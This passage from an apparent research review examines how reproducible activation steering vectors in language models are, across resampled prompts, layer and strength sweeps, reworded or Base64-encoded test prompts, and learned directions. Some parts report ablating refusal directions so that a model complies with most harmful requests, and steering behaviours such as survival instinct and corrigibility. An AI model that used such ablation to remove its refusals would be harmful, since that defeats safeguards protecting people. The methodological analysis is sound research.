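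Directional agreement falls as r rises. For a well-estimated vector, the typical cosine with a single pair is about 1/√(1 + r), which is 0.41 for r = 5 and 0.14 for r = 50. So steering tends to fail for the same behaviours that need many pairs to give a stable vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis extending this work, also finds that vectors that converge faster tend to steer better. Collecting more pairs makes the vector more repeatable but leaves the pairs just as scattered.

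The other predictor is separability. Braun and colleagues measured it by projecting the positive and negative activations onto the line through their means, then dividing the distance between the means by the spread around them. When the two groups hardly overlapped, steering had larger effects and moved fewer samples in the wrong direction.

This appears to conflict with *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which concludes that separation predicts steering success poorly. In that paper, the raw distance between positive and negative activations shrank while steering improved, but a small, noisy sample inflates raw distance. Dividing the distance by the spread of the activations gives a smaller value when they are noisy, so both findings can be right.

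Braun's thesis attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way than a single direction can capture. This would produce scattered differences, but so would a dataset that mixes several behaviours under one label, even if the model represents each behaviour by a single direction. Directional agreement can't distinguish these explanations. The evidence also comes from only one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions.

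### Twenty-three methods and five subsets

Yang and colleagues extended the resampling test to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, using the five subsets of 24 labelled examples described earlier. A language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction and reading fluently. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a reply that gets a zero on any of them scores zero overall.

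They report two numbers for each method. Mean gain is the improvement over the unsteered model. Sample sensitivity is the standard deviation of that gain across the five subsets, computed for each concept separately and then averaged over 50 concepts. Some of the results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Method | What the training examples determine | Mean gain | Sample sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | nothing | 0.785 | 0 |
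| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | direction and strength at each token | 0.628 | 0.119 |
| SAE, fixed feature | nothing | 0.027 | 0 |
| Difference in means | direction | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| SAE-A, feature chosen from the examples | which feature to use | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| Difference in means, random labels | an uninformative direction | −0.017 | 0.034 |

The sensitivities are hard to interpret without the gains. A-PSR had one of the largest sensitivities, but it was only a fifth of the method's gain. For the difference in means, the sensitivity was one and a half times the gain, so for a typical concept a different draw of 24 examples could easily have turned a small improvement into a small loss. The method with the lowest sensitivity above zero, 0.027, made the score slightly worse.

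In the control with random labels, the direction carries no information about the concept, yet its gain still varied by 0.034 between subsets. Any change to a vector can change the text, and different texts get different grades. This could also explain most of the 0.039 spread for the difference in means, in which case that spread is weak evidence of how well 24 examples locate the concept.

These spreads are for single concepts. Averages over 50 concepts vary much less. If the errors are independent between concepts, the spread of 0.039 shrinks to about 0.006. A ranking of methods could therefore stay the same with new training examples, even though a researcher who needs one particular vector cannot count on getting the same result twice.

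The difference in means did much better with all 144 examples per concept, with a gain of 0.219 in a separate test by Yang and colleagues. That test used English prompts, other concepts and sampled text, but these changes account for only part of the increase. Prompting and the fixed SAE feature, which do not use the examples, each gained only about 0.05 more than before. Some of the loss with small samples may come from the steering strength rather than the vector's direction. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full data and kept it for the subsets, and vectors from few examples tend to work best at lower strengths.

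### Why the sparse autoencoder scores zero

The SAE method scores zero because all five of its runs were identical. Yang and colleagues took their concepts from the published feature list of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had already trained. For each concept, the method adds the direction of the listed feature, without retraining the dictionary or using the 24 examples. The prompting baselines score zero for the same reason.

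SAE-A uses the same dictionary but picks the feature that best separates positive from negative examples, measured by the probability that the feature is more active on a random positive example than on a random negative one. Choosing the feature from the examples raised the sensitivity from 0 to 0.090, about ten times the method's mean gain. With only 24 examples and thousands of features, several features probably separate the examples equally well, so a new subset can easily change which one is picked. The five subsets give no information about a newly trained dictionary, which might not contain the listed feature.

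### When the features change but their average does not

CircuitSteer averages many SAE features instead of choosing one. When Saadatinia and colleagues redrew its contrastive prompts, the steering vectors were more consistent across draws than the links between features, as described earlier. The steering effects varied little, with toxicity falling by an average of 0.175 (standard deviation 0.011) and sycophancy by 0.073 (standard deviation 0.003).

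The vectors agreed better than the links partly because of averaging and partly because the two were measured on different scales. If two equally long lists have a Jaccard overlap of J, they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their items. If all the feature directions are perpendicular, that fraction is also the cosine between the two averages. For toxicity, the selected features overlapped by 0.86, which predicts a cosine of 0.93. The measured cosine was 0.90, so the vector was no more stable than the list of features behind it. For sycophancy, an overlap of 0.62 predicts a cosine of 0.77, but the measured cosine was 0.97. The features that changed must have been replaced by others pointing in similar directions, or have contributed little to the average.

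Two draws allow only one comparison with each other, and the same paper reports a less favourable comparison with the original prompt split. What appear to be the same two sycophancy draws had an average cosine of 0.77 with the original and shared only 0.22 of its links. Their effect was still almost the same, at 0.073 compared with 0.070 for the original. The behaviour therefore recurred more reliably than the vector, and the vector more reliably than the links.

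That stability disappeared when Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts and replaced only the prompts they are contrasted with. With unrelated web text as the contrast, only 7% of the links survived and the cosine fell to 0.60, but the method still reduced toxicity by 0.118, compared with 0.167 in the reference run. For sycophancy, ordinary web text or Wikipedia articles reduced the effect to zero. The researchers point out that such text lacks the multiple-choice format of the sycophancy prompts, so the contrast captures the format instead of the behaviour.

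Their explanation doesn't account for another result. Redividing the original pool of prompts had left the reduction in sycophancy intact, but a fresh set of contrast prompts from the same domain gave a cosine of only 0.45 and cut the reduction from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 they require elsewhere before counting an effect. Resampling from one pool therefore overstated how reproducible the steering was, even for new contrast prompts from the same domain.

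### Changing the prompts being steered

In the experiments so far, the contrastive prompts changed while the prompts being steered stayed much the same. Other researchers keep the vector and change the prompts they steer. A vector could pass either kind of test and fail the other. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) rewords the test questions. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the text around the questions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) relabels the possible answers.

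| Experiment | Change to the contrastive prompts | Change to the steered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | template | none |
| Yang and colleagues, five subsets | sample | none |
| Saadatinia and colleagues | sample or source | none |
| Yang and colleagues, language test | none | language |
| Le and Le, main test | none | wording |
| Le and Le, rebuilt vectors | wording | wording |
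| Ding and colleagues | none | framing, encoding or language |
| Gao and colleagues | none | answer labels |

Tan and colleagues had found that steering vectors can fail when a test prompt has an added instruction or a different system prompt. Le and Le tested whether smaller changes would have the same effect. They applied four steering methods to five models, using yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. Three attack programs changed the questions by substituting synonyms, altering characters or having another model fill in masked words. Each program searched for a version with a similar meaning that gave the lowest probability of the target answer under steering, and stopped once that probability fell below 0.3.

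The main measure, directional robustness, is the share of questions on which steering still raises the target answer relative to the unsteered model. Its largest drop was 64 percentage points, from 74% to 10%, for a vector from principal component analysis (PCA) on Qwen3-14B with questions about self-improvement. For a difference-in-means vector in the same setting, it fell from 81% to 33%. On the largest model, it did not fall for several combinations of method and trait, but many of those had started near 50%, where steering raises the target answer no more often than it lowers it.

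The programs searched for wordings that minimise the steered probability of an answer. Such a search tends to select wordings on which steering works badly, so these numbers do not measure how much steering varies between ordinary paraphrases. Le and Le also count how often rewording weakens steering by any amount. A random change of wording should weaken it about half the time, so their rates of 0.50 to 0.70 on the largest model are not far from chance. Their rates above 0.9 for several methods on Llama-3.2-3B are harder to attribute to chance.

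After the 64-point drop, the vector helped on only 10% of the questions, but if rewording had merely made it useless, it should have helped on about half. Before the attack, this PCA vector had raised the average probability of the target answer only from 0.80 to 0.81. It may have slightly strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred. That would have raised the target's probability on most of the original questions and lowered it once the search had made the model prefer another answer. Random paraphrases that leave the model's preference unchanged would test this.

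Le and Le also ran the same search on the training questions and built new vectors from the results. On the medium and large models, the new PCA and difference-in-means vectors steered somewhat better than the original vectors on reworded test questions, and usually did no worse on unchanged ones. So part of the failure came from a mismatch between training and test wording. The rewording also changed which layer an automatic method selected, so the operating point depends on the prompts too.

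### Comparing with the unsteered model

In their benchmark, Ding and colleagues keep the vector and its strength fixed and change how the test question is presented. They add a preamble that assigns the model a role, change the template, translate the question or encode it in Base64, which turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. Their score is the average probability that the steered model gives to the target answer. A method's retention is its score on the changed prompts divided by its score on the original prompts.

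New roles and templates had mixed effects. With a difference-in-means vector, adding a role preamble lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score on hallucination questions from 0.78 to 0.67 but raised the 13B model's score on refusal questions from 0.75 to 0.86. The retention ratio leaves out the unsteered model's score under the same preamble, so we can't tell from it whether the preamble changed the effect of steering or would have changed the model's answers even without steering.

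Ding and colleagues report retention on refusal for two methods on four models, and only one of the eight combinations passed their robustness test. Base64 was the worst case for all eight, bringing every score to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what a model would get by guessing between two answers because it could not read the question. Retention, the ratio of the score after the attack to the score before it, therefore depended almost entirely on the starting score. The difference in means passed on Gemma-7B, where it fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and so kept 83% of its score. On Llama-2-7B-chat the same method failed because it started higher, at 0.77, so falling to 0.51 left it with 66%.

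Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their language test by subtracting the unsteered model's score in each language. They built their vectors from English examples and applied them to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference-in-means method kept 46% of its English gain on Gemma-2-2B and 88% on the 9B model. On the 2B model, it raised the concept grade by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the damage to fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. Grading the two effects separately is more useful than reporting a single retention score, because it shows that the intended effect survived while a side effect grew.

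### Does the vector control the answer or its label?

Gao and colleagues changed only the labels of the answers. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for "acceptable" from contrastive prompts in which A means "acceptable" and B means "unacceptable", then swaps the letters at test time. The vector should now favour B if it controls the judgement, but still favour A if it controls the label.

A test of this kind used NormBank, a dataset about social norms, with three possible answers labelled A, B and C. After the labels were reassigned among the answers, the difference-in-means vector followed the labels from the contrastive prompts more than the meaning of the answers. In further tests with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, and with the answers in a different order, the effect followed the label's index, not the row in which the answer appeared. In three models, a second steering method, similar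 to one that adjusts individual attention heads, also followed the label more than the meaning.

Gao and colleagues isolated, within the vector, a component to which the model's output is especially sensitive. This component held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect on the labels. Two vectors of equal length that shared only this component, and were otherwise perpendicular, would have a cosine of about 0.15 and nearly the same effect on the labels.

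That may help explain why the vectors from Braun and colleagues' seven templates had similar average effects despite cosines as low as 0.07. Their measure also depends on the logits of the answer tokens, so the vectors could share a small component that affects those tokens but otherwise differ. Their datasets and model are different, so this explanation remains a guess until someone repeats their comparison with relabelled answers.

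Contrastive prompts can avoid the problem if each label stands for the target behaviour in half of the pairs, because the contribution of the labels then cancels in the average. Redrawing the pairs without changing the labels does not help. When the same label stands for the target behaviour in every pair, the labels' contribution is the same in every d_i, so it lengthens μ without adding to the variance. That lowers r and brings the cosine between resampled vectors closer to 1, so the artefact makes the vector more reproducible.

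## Sweeps over layer, strength and token position

Two laboratories using the same steering vectors can get different results if they add them at different layers or strengths. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of layer by steering Llama-3.1-8B towards humour and sycophancy at once. They added a difference-in-means vector for each trait at a single layer, and varied that layer from 4 to 28 while keeping the coefficient fixed. A language model graded the replies from 0 to 10 for the traits and from 0 to 100 for coherence.

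The trait score was 0.7 at layers 4 and 28 but 6.1 at layer 16. Coherence at layer 16 was only 50, and Ghasemi and colleagues describe the replies there as largely gibberish. Selecting a layer by trait score alone would therefore have led to one where most replies were unusable.

The sweep may also have varied more than the layer. The residual stream's typical length changes with depth, so a fixed coefficient gives a relatively bigger push at some layers than at others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, corrects for this by reporting a relative strength,

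η = ‖αv‖ / r,

where r is the average length of the unsteered residual vector at that layer. A sweep at constant η would show whether layer 16 is special or simply received a bigger push.

Strength has a narrow useful range. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Ghasemi and colleagues averaged over all pairs of five traits and multiplied the strength of the difference-in-means vectors by different amounts:

| Multiplier | Trait score | Coherence |
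|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.0 |

Doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 halved coherence, and no strength raised the trait score by more than 0.03. On the Llama pair, the score peaked at twice the calibrated strength, where coherence had fallen from 92 to 73.

In their main experiments, they calibrate these vectors to the largest strength that keeps the text coherent. This rule is reasonable, but it picks a strength close to the point where the text breaks down. A vector from a small sample of prompts tends to be longer, as the previous section explained, so using the same coefficient with a new sample could push the model past that point.

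### One strength for many prompts

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation of why the same steering vector has different effects on different prompts. For each prompt, they define an axis from the model's current representation to that of a fluent output expressing the target concept. They then split the steering vector into a part along this axis, a part perpendicular to it, and a small remainder.

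The part of the steering vector along the axis moves the model towards the concept. The perpendicular part mixes the target concept with others, and it helps only if the target's contribution outweighs the rest. A researcher who knows the axis can calculate the length of the perpendicular part, but not whether it will help or hinder, because many mixtures of concepts produce the same axis. Two prompts could therefore need different strengths even if the steering vector makes the same angle with both their axes.

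This would explain why a vector with a good average effect moves many samples the wrong way. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report evidence for the predicted structure across 100 concepts and several models. But the structure is of limited use for choosing a strength in advance, because finding the axis requires a fluent output that already expresses the concept.

### Token position

The vector also depends on which token supplies the activations. In multiple-choice prompts, researchers usually take them at the answer letter, but free text has no obvious equivalent. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared activations averaged over the whole reply, taken at the last token of the reply, and taken at the last token of the prompt. For the last option, a system prompt told the model to show the behaviour or its opposite.

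They tried every vector at 22 layers and five strengths, so the scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are what each option achieved after a full search.

| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | Average over reply | Last token of reply | Last token of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 0.25–0.28 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, survival instinct | 0.33–0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
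| Gemma-2-9B, myopic reward | 0.26–0.33 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, sycophancy | 0.39–0.41 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Steering appears to barely affect survival instinct in Qwen when activations are averaged over the reply, but to control it almost completely when they are taken from the last token of the prompt. The two methods also differ in their use of the system prompt, which is included when recording activations only in the prompt-token version.

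The unsteered scores give a sense of the noise. They should not depend on how the steering vector is built, yet for myopic reward on Llama they ranged from 0.30 to 0.39. With only 32 test prompts per behaviour, gaps of less than about 0.1 mean little, but the largest gaps in the table are five or six times that size.

### Which settings do searches choose?

Siu and colleagues list the layer and coefficient that each of their searches selected. For reducing extrinsic hallucination (factual claims unsupported by the context or the training data) on Llama-3.1-8B, the layers selected for the five methods were 8, 10, 14, 16 and 24, which span almost the whole search range. They found little agreement among methods for other concepts either.

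The results for Qwen-2.5-7B suggest a simpler explanation for this than each method finding a different mechanism. Siu and colleagues ran three versions of one method, which adds a difference in means from multiple-choice prompts. The standard version discards settings with large side effects, the second omits this filter, and the third steers only when a prompt resembles the target kind.

| Version | Layer | Coefficient | Validation score |
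|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 2 | 0.140 |
| No filter | 9 | −3 | 0.135 |
| Conditional | 15 | 2 | 0.140 |

The validation set has 200 questions, so these scores differ by a single question. The layers are far apart, and one version pushes in the opposite direction. Dropping the filter only adds settings to the search, so it should not have lowered the best score. The drop suggests that scores vary slightly between runs. On Gemma-2-2B, one setting (the first principal component at layer 6 with coefficient −3) scored 0.120 in one version and 0.115 in another, despite greedy decoding.

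Steering had almost no effect on extrinsic hallucination in these two models. The settings in the search were therefore nearly tied, and the top-scoring layer is little evidence of where the model represents hallucination.

Searches for the best layer agree better when steering works. For refusal, Siu and colleagues' two ablation methods succeeded at layers 12 and 14 on Llama-3.1-8B and at layers 15 and 19 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Raj used different prompts and added the vector instead of ablating it, and chose layer 13 on the same Llama model and layer 18 on the same Qwen model.

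The filter for side effects can matter more than the choice of layer. It rejects a setting if the average KL divergence on ordinary instructions, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities shift, exceeds 0.1. Llama complied with 1.2% of harmful validation requests under the LAT method with the filter and 57.8% without it. Under the method based on principal components, it complied with 6.6% with the filter and 52.4% without it. On Gemma-2-2B, no setting of the standard ablation method passed the filter, although one reached 72.3% without it. Whether these directions appear to control refusal therefore depends on how large a side effect the researcher accepts.

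### The best of many settings

Choosing the highest-scoring setting in a sweep also makes that setting look better than it is. Suppose that 100 settings are equally good and that their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen setting will look about 5 points better than it is.

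More generally, for n equally good settings,

bias ≈ c_n σ √(1 − ρ).

Here σ is the standard error, c_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (about 1.2 for 5 draws, 1.7 for 15 and 2.5 for 100), and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two settings. Edits at neighbouring layers tend to produce similar answers to the same questions, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the bias in the example, to 2.5 points.

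Repeating the search does not reveal this bias, because each laboratory that runs it on fresh validation data will pick a setting whose score is about 5 points too high. Their best scores will therefore agree even if steering does nothing. Measuring the chosen setting on new questions removes the bias. The bias is smaller when one setting is much better than the others, because luck then rarely decides which setting scores highest.

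The example is close to the conditions in Siu and colleagues' benchmark. A score of 12% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and they tried more than 50 settings for their additive methods on Llama. They report final results on separate test questions, so this bias does not affect the effect sizes, but the chosen layers still depend on chance.

Held-out questions cannot show how much of a genuine improvement comes from the direction itself, because some combination of layer and strength may make even a random vector useful. In a language-steering experiment, random vectors with tuned settings came within 0.19 to 1.29 points of the real vectors on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. To isolate the direction's contribution, random vectors need the same search as the real one. Raj does not run such a search for the control directions,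 but either copies the real vector's strength or matches its effect on unrelated prompts.

### Freezing the operating point before the test

Raj separates the search from the test more strictly than most steering experiments do. The study splits the prompts for each of seven behaviours into three sets, one for building the vector, one for validation and one for the final test. For sycophancy, these sets contain 900, 300 and 300 examples. The other six behaviours are refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AI systems. The models are instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

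1. Compute a difference in means at every layer and rescale it to the average length of the seven behaviours' vectors at that layer.
2. Choose the layer on the validation set. The score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two possible answers. A scan of all layers with coefficients −1 and +1 finds a promising one. A finer search then tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of nine layers around it, and selects the layer with the largest combined gain from steering up and down.
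3. Choose the strength at that layer, separately for each direction. For every coefficient, measure the change in accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning). A coefficient is allowed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on each change is no worse than the permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Keep the allowed coefficient with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if none helps.
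4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on unused behavioural and capability questions.

A setting passes if the lower bound on its behavioural gain is above zero and all three capability benchmarks again stay within the limit. If a setting fails, Raj never chooses a new one.

The behavioural effects were almost the same on validation and test data. Across 109 distinct non-zero settings, the average gain was 0.125 on validation data and 0.124 on test data, with an average absolute difference of 0.019 and a rank correlation of 0.945. The correlation alone could be misleading, because the settings include weak and strong versions of the same vectors, and the strong ones will usually rank higher on both datasets. The nearly identical averages are better evidence that selection bias was small.

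Far fewer settings also stayed within the capability limit:

| Permitted loss | Non-zero settings, out of 56 | Survived both tests | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 passed the capability test. At the 3-point limit, 48 of 55 kept the effect and 44 passed the test. These counts exclude cases where the search selected no steering, which happened 32 times at the strictest limit.

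### Why harmlessness is harder to replicate

The capability test leaves less margin for error than the behavioural test. An average behavioural gain of 12 points can shrink considerably and still be above zero, but capability loss has to stay within a few points on all three benchmarks, and the lower confidence bound, not just the estimate, has to meet that limit.

By a rough calculation, even a harmless setting would often fail the 1-point limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model answers correctly on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The true change in accuracy is zero, and the standard error of the measured change is √(0.05/1,500), or about 0.6 points. The lower confidence bound is then about 1 point below the measured change, so the setting would pass one benchmark only about half the time and all three even less often. With a 3-point limit, it would almost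 always pass. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds instead of actual damage.

The selection rule adds to the problem because it picks the setting with the largest behavioural gain within the limit, which tends to favour strengths close to the limit. Some of these strengths qualify only because the model happened to do well on the selection questions, and that luck does not carry over to new ones. This selection bias affects the estimate of harm more than the estimate of the behavioural effect.

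Three benchmarks are also far too few to establish harmlessness. With the settings frozen at the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 questions, and the loss was clear in just 14 of 56 individual cases, so the average is more informative than any single result. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary writing, rose by 6.63%, and rose more at larger η.

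The behavioural effect has limits too, because the held-out questions were multiple-choice like the validation ones. In free text, a language model graded each behaviour from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended both when steering toward it and when steering against it. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it. The frozen settings therefore replicated well on new questions of the same kind but not reliably on a different kind of output.

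Raj splits the data once and builds each vector once, so the close match between validation and test shows how stable a finished intervention is on new questions, but not whether a new set of contrastive prompts would lead to the same choice of layer and strength.

### Predicting a good layer

Hundia and colleagues tried to avoid most of the search by predicting the layer from the activations that supply the steering vector. At each layer, they calculate the measure of separability that predicted which datasets respond well to steering,

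d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2),

where m and s² are the mean and variance of each group's projections onto the line through the two means. Here it ranks the layers for a single behaviour, and it requires no steered runs.

On multiple-choice questions, they compared the highest-ranked layers with the best layer from a full search of 22, trying five strengths at each. Using only the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the full search's improvement. Using validation data to choose among the top three raised the median to 97%. The full search took 110 steered runs, compared with 5 for the top layer and 15 for the top three.

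A shorter search should also reduce selection bias. Each validation set has 50 questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 5.7 points. If all the settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best validation score would overstate the true accuracy by an average of about 14 points after 110 runs, 10 after 15 and 7 after 5. The final scores avoid this inflation because they come from separate test questions. A shorter search should still make the choice of layer more repeatable, because fewer settings would nearly tie.

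In free text, the quality of the prediction depended on token position:

| Source of activations | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of reply | 33% | 90% |

Some individual cases were much worse than these medians. For hallucination on Llama with the last prompt token, steering at the top layer scored 0.44, while the best layer scored 0.97. The activations in that version come from prompts with opposite instructions, so d′ may partly measure how easily the instruction can be read from the model's state, and the layer where that is easiest need not be the one where steering works best. For survival instinct on Llama, using averages over the reply, the best of the top three layers scored 0.50, compared with 0.76 from the full search. For corrigibility on Qwen, using the last token of the reply,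 the best of the top three scored 0.60, compared with 0.93 from the full search.

Hundia and colleagues also tested whether they could use the same line to tell if steering had worked on an individual example. They ran the steered reply through the unsteered model, checked which side of the midpoint its activation fell on, and compared this with the actual behaviour using the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance). On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was at least 0.92 for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, where d′ was much lower. In free text, the results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and token positions, so a high d′ can help researchers choose a layer, but they still need to check the replies.

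## Repeated searches for a direction and repeated training of the model

The sweeps in the previous section searched for a layer and a strength but computed the vector with a fixed formula. Some methods also search for the vector, starting from an arbitrary direction and adjusting it by gradient descent until the edit has the desired effect. Two such searches on the same model can end at different directions, and if both edits work equally well, it is impossible to tell from their scores that the directions differ.

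### Learning a direction by gradient descent

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, gave language models invented drug names such as "dimicillin", which joins a meaningless stem to a real drug ending. Asked what the drug was, the models often chose the description that the ending implies, although another option was that the drug does not exist. To find what controls this choice in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the researchers used a one-dimensional version of distributed alignment search, the method of Geiger and colleagues. Each pair consists of a base prompt on which the model accepts the drug as real and a source prompt, with the same drug ending, on which it rejects it. If h_b and h_s are the activations at the last token of each name, the swap along a unit vector u gives

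h′ = h_b + (u·(h_s − h_b))u.

Gradient descent adjusts u so that the model's probabilities for the four answers match those on the source prompt as closely as possible. The search also uses each pair with the base and source prompts swapped.

The search worked best at layers 7 to 10, where swapping a single component removed about 85% of the difference in probabilities and changed the model's top answer to the source's answer in 45% of cases.

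A seed can affect this search through the starting value of u and the pairs drawn for each round of training. Mo and colleagues ran four seeds at each of the four layers, and each seed also had its own split of the drug stems into training, validation and test sets. The spread between their runs therefore combines noise from the search and from the data. Separating the two would require running the search from several starting values on one split and from one starting value on several splits.

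The researchers chose layer 8, which had the best average performance and relatively low variance. A standard deviation estimated from four runs is uncertain by about 40%, so small differences in variance between neighbouring layers mean little. Choosing a layer partly for its low variance also makes it look steadier than it is, because of the same selection bias that inflates the best score in a sweep.

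They then averaged the four directions from layer 8 into a steering vector. At the largest strength, this learned vector turned 84% of confident acceptances into rejections and 76% of confident rejections into acceptances. A difference in means from the same kind of examples turned only 30% of confident rejections into acceptances.

The success of the average does not show that the four searches found similar directions. If four unit vectors all have cosine c with each other, each has a cosine of √((1 + 3c)/4) with their average. That is 0.96 for c = 0.9 and 0.5 for perpendicular vectors (c = 0). The average of four unrelated directions that each work could therefore also work, given enough strength. Mo and colleagues do not report the cosines between the four directions, which would show how similar they are.

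Averaging makes the final direction more repeatable. In the earlier example of learned vectors that keep part of their random start, two single runs had a cosine of only 0.5. Two averages of four such runs each would have a cosine of 0.8, because the leftover random parts partly cancel. The signs must be aligned before averaging. The swap is the same for u and −u, so two runs can return the same axis with opposite signs, and averaging them unaligned would cancel the part they share.

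### The same medical concepts from a second seed

Other searches return a set of directions instead of one. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* pairs activations from medical texts with similar activations from general texts and trains an SAE with only 16 features on the differences. Language models then evaluate the effect of steering with each feature's direction and discard directions that are irrelevant, inconsistent or redundant.

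Repeating the whole procedure with a second seed gave these results for the medical data. The score measures how similar the concepts introduced by a direction are across 128 instructions, averaged over the directions kept.

| Model and layer | Directions kept, first seed | Directions kept, second seed | Score, first seed | Score, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 4 | 6 | 0.331 | 0.307 |
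| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 4 | 6 | 0.329 | 0.348 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 2 | 3 | 0.455 | 0.358 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 4 | 4 | 0.406 | 0.408 |

At layer 23 of Llama, the labels from the two seeds matched one for one: treatment, research studies, the word "patients", and inflammation or immunity. At layer 15, cell signalling and disease appeared with both seeds, and research language appeared only with the second. At layer 20 of Qwen, the second seed added a less medical direction, which the judges labelled "fabricated factual details".

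Some of the change in the counts may come from the judges. A direction is kept only if its average rating exceeds a threshold and more than half of the judges vote for it, so a borderline direction can be dropped even if it hasn't changed. The score of the plain difference in means, which needs no SAE, changed by up to 0.021 between the seeds, which gives a rough estimate of this noise. The drop of 0.097 at layer 15 of Llama is much larger, but it compares an average over two directions with an average over three.

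The comparison covers the vectors' labels and scores but not their cosine similarities. Two vectors that both make a model talk about disease could be nearly perpendicular, so matching labels are weaker evidence of reproducibility than matching directions. The comparison supports the claim that the procedure tends to recover the same medical themes, but doesn't establish that it recovers the same vectors.

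### Ablating a language axis

Directional ablation may also fail to stop a behaviour that adding the same direction can produce. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested both adding and removing the direction that separates Chinese from English in Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

For each layer, the method collects activations from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, subtracts their overall mean μ and finds the 150 main axes of variation. It keeps the axis d on which the two languages differ most, measured by Cohen's d. The calculation involves no random start, so a second run on the same sentences should return the same axis, unless two axes separate the languages almost equally well and rounding decides between them. The ablation is

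h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d.

Unlike the basic formula for directional ablation, this sets the component along d to its average over both languages instead of zero.

The unedited Qwen model wrote 89.0% of its characters in Chinese script when given Chinese prompts. Ablation at early and middle layers left that share unchanged, but ablation at the last layer reduced it to 17.6%. In Llama, last-layer ablation reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav concludes that the output language is determined in the late layers and that the models default to English when the signal for another language disappears.

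A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that ablation may move the activation too little to switch the language at earlier layers, whether or not the output language is already determined there. The steering experiments measure strength in units of the average distance between the two languages along d. With equally many sentences in each language, μ lies halfway between them, so ablation moves a typical Chinese activation by about half a unit. When Srivastav added the vector instead, the settings that switched the language well at layers 17 to 20 used 2 or 3 units, but half a unit was enough at the last layer. Comparing ablation with half a unit of steering at each layer would test this explanation.

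Even a complete ablation at one layer can fail, because later layers can read the language from other directions and write it back along d. This cannot happen when the ablation is at the last layer. Srivastav also finds that removing one axis does not fully suppress a language, especially Spanish, and suggests that the model stores language redundantly across several dimensions.

Results from the last layer are hard to interpret, though, because steering there tended to make the text repetitive, and a falling share of Chinese characters could mean either fluent English or broken text. The study compared its steering vectors with random vectors of equal length but reports no such comparison for ablation. The main support for its finding is that the same effect appeared in two separately trained models, which is more informative than rerunning a calculation with no random steps.

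### One refusal direction or several?

Researchers have argued most about whether a direction is unique when the behavior is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues claimed that one direction determines whether a model refuses a request. Their evidence was that adding the direction induces refusal and ablating it suppresses refusal.

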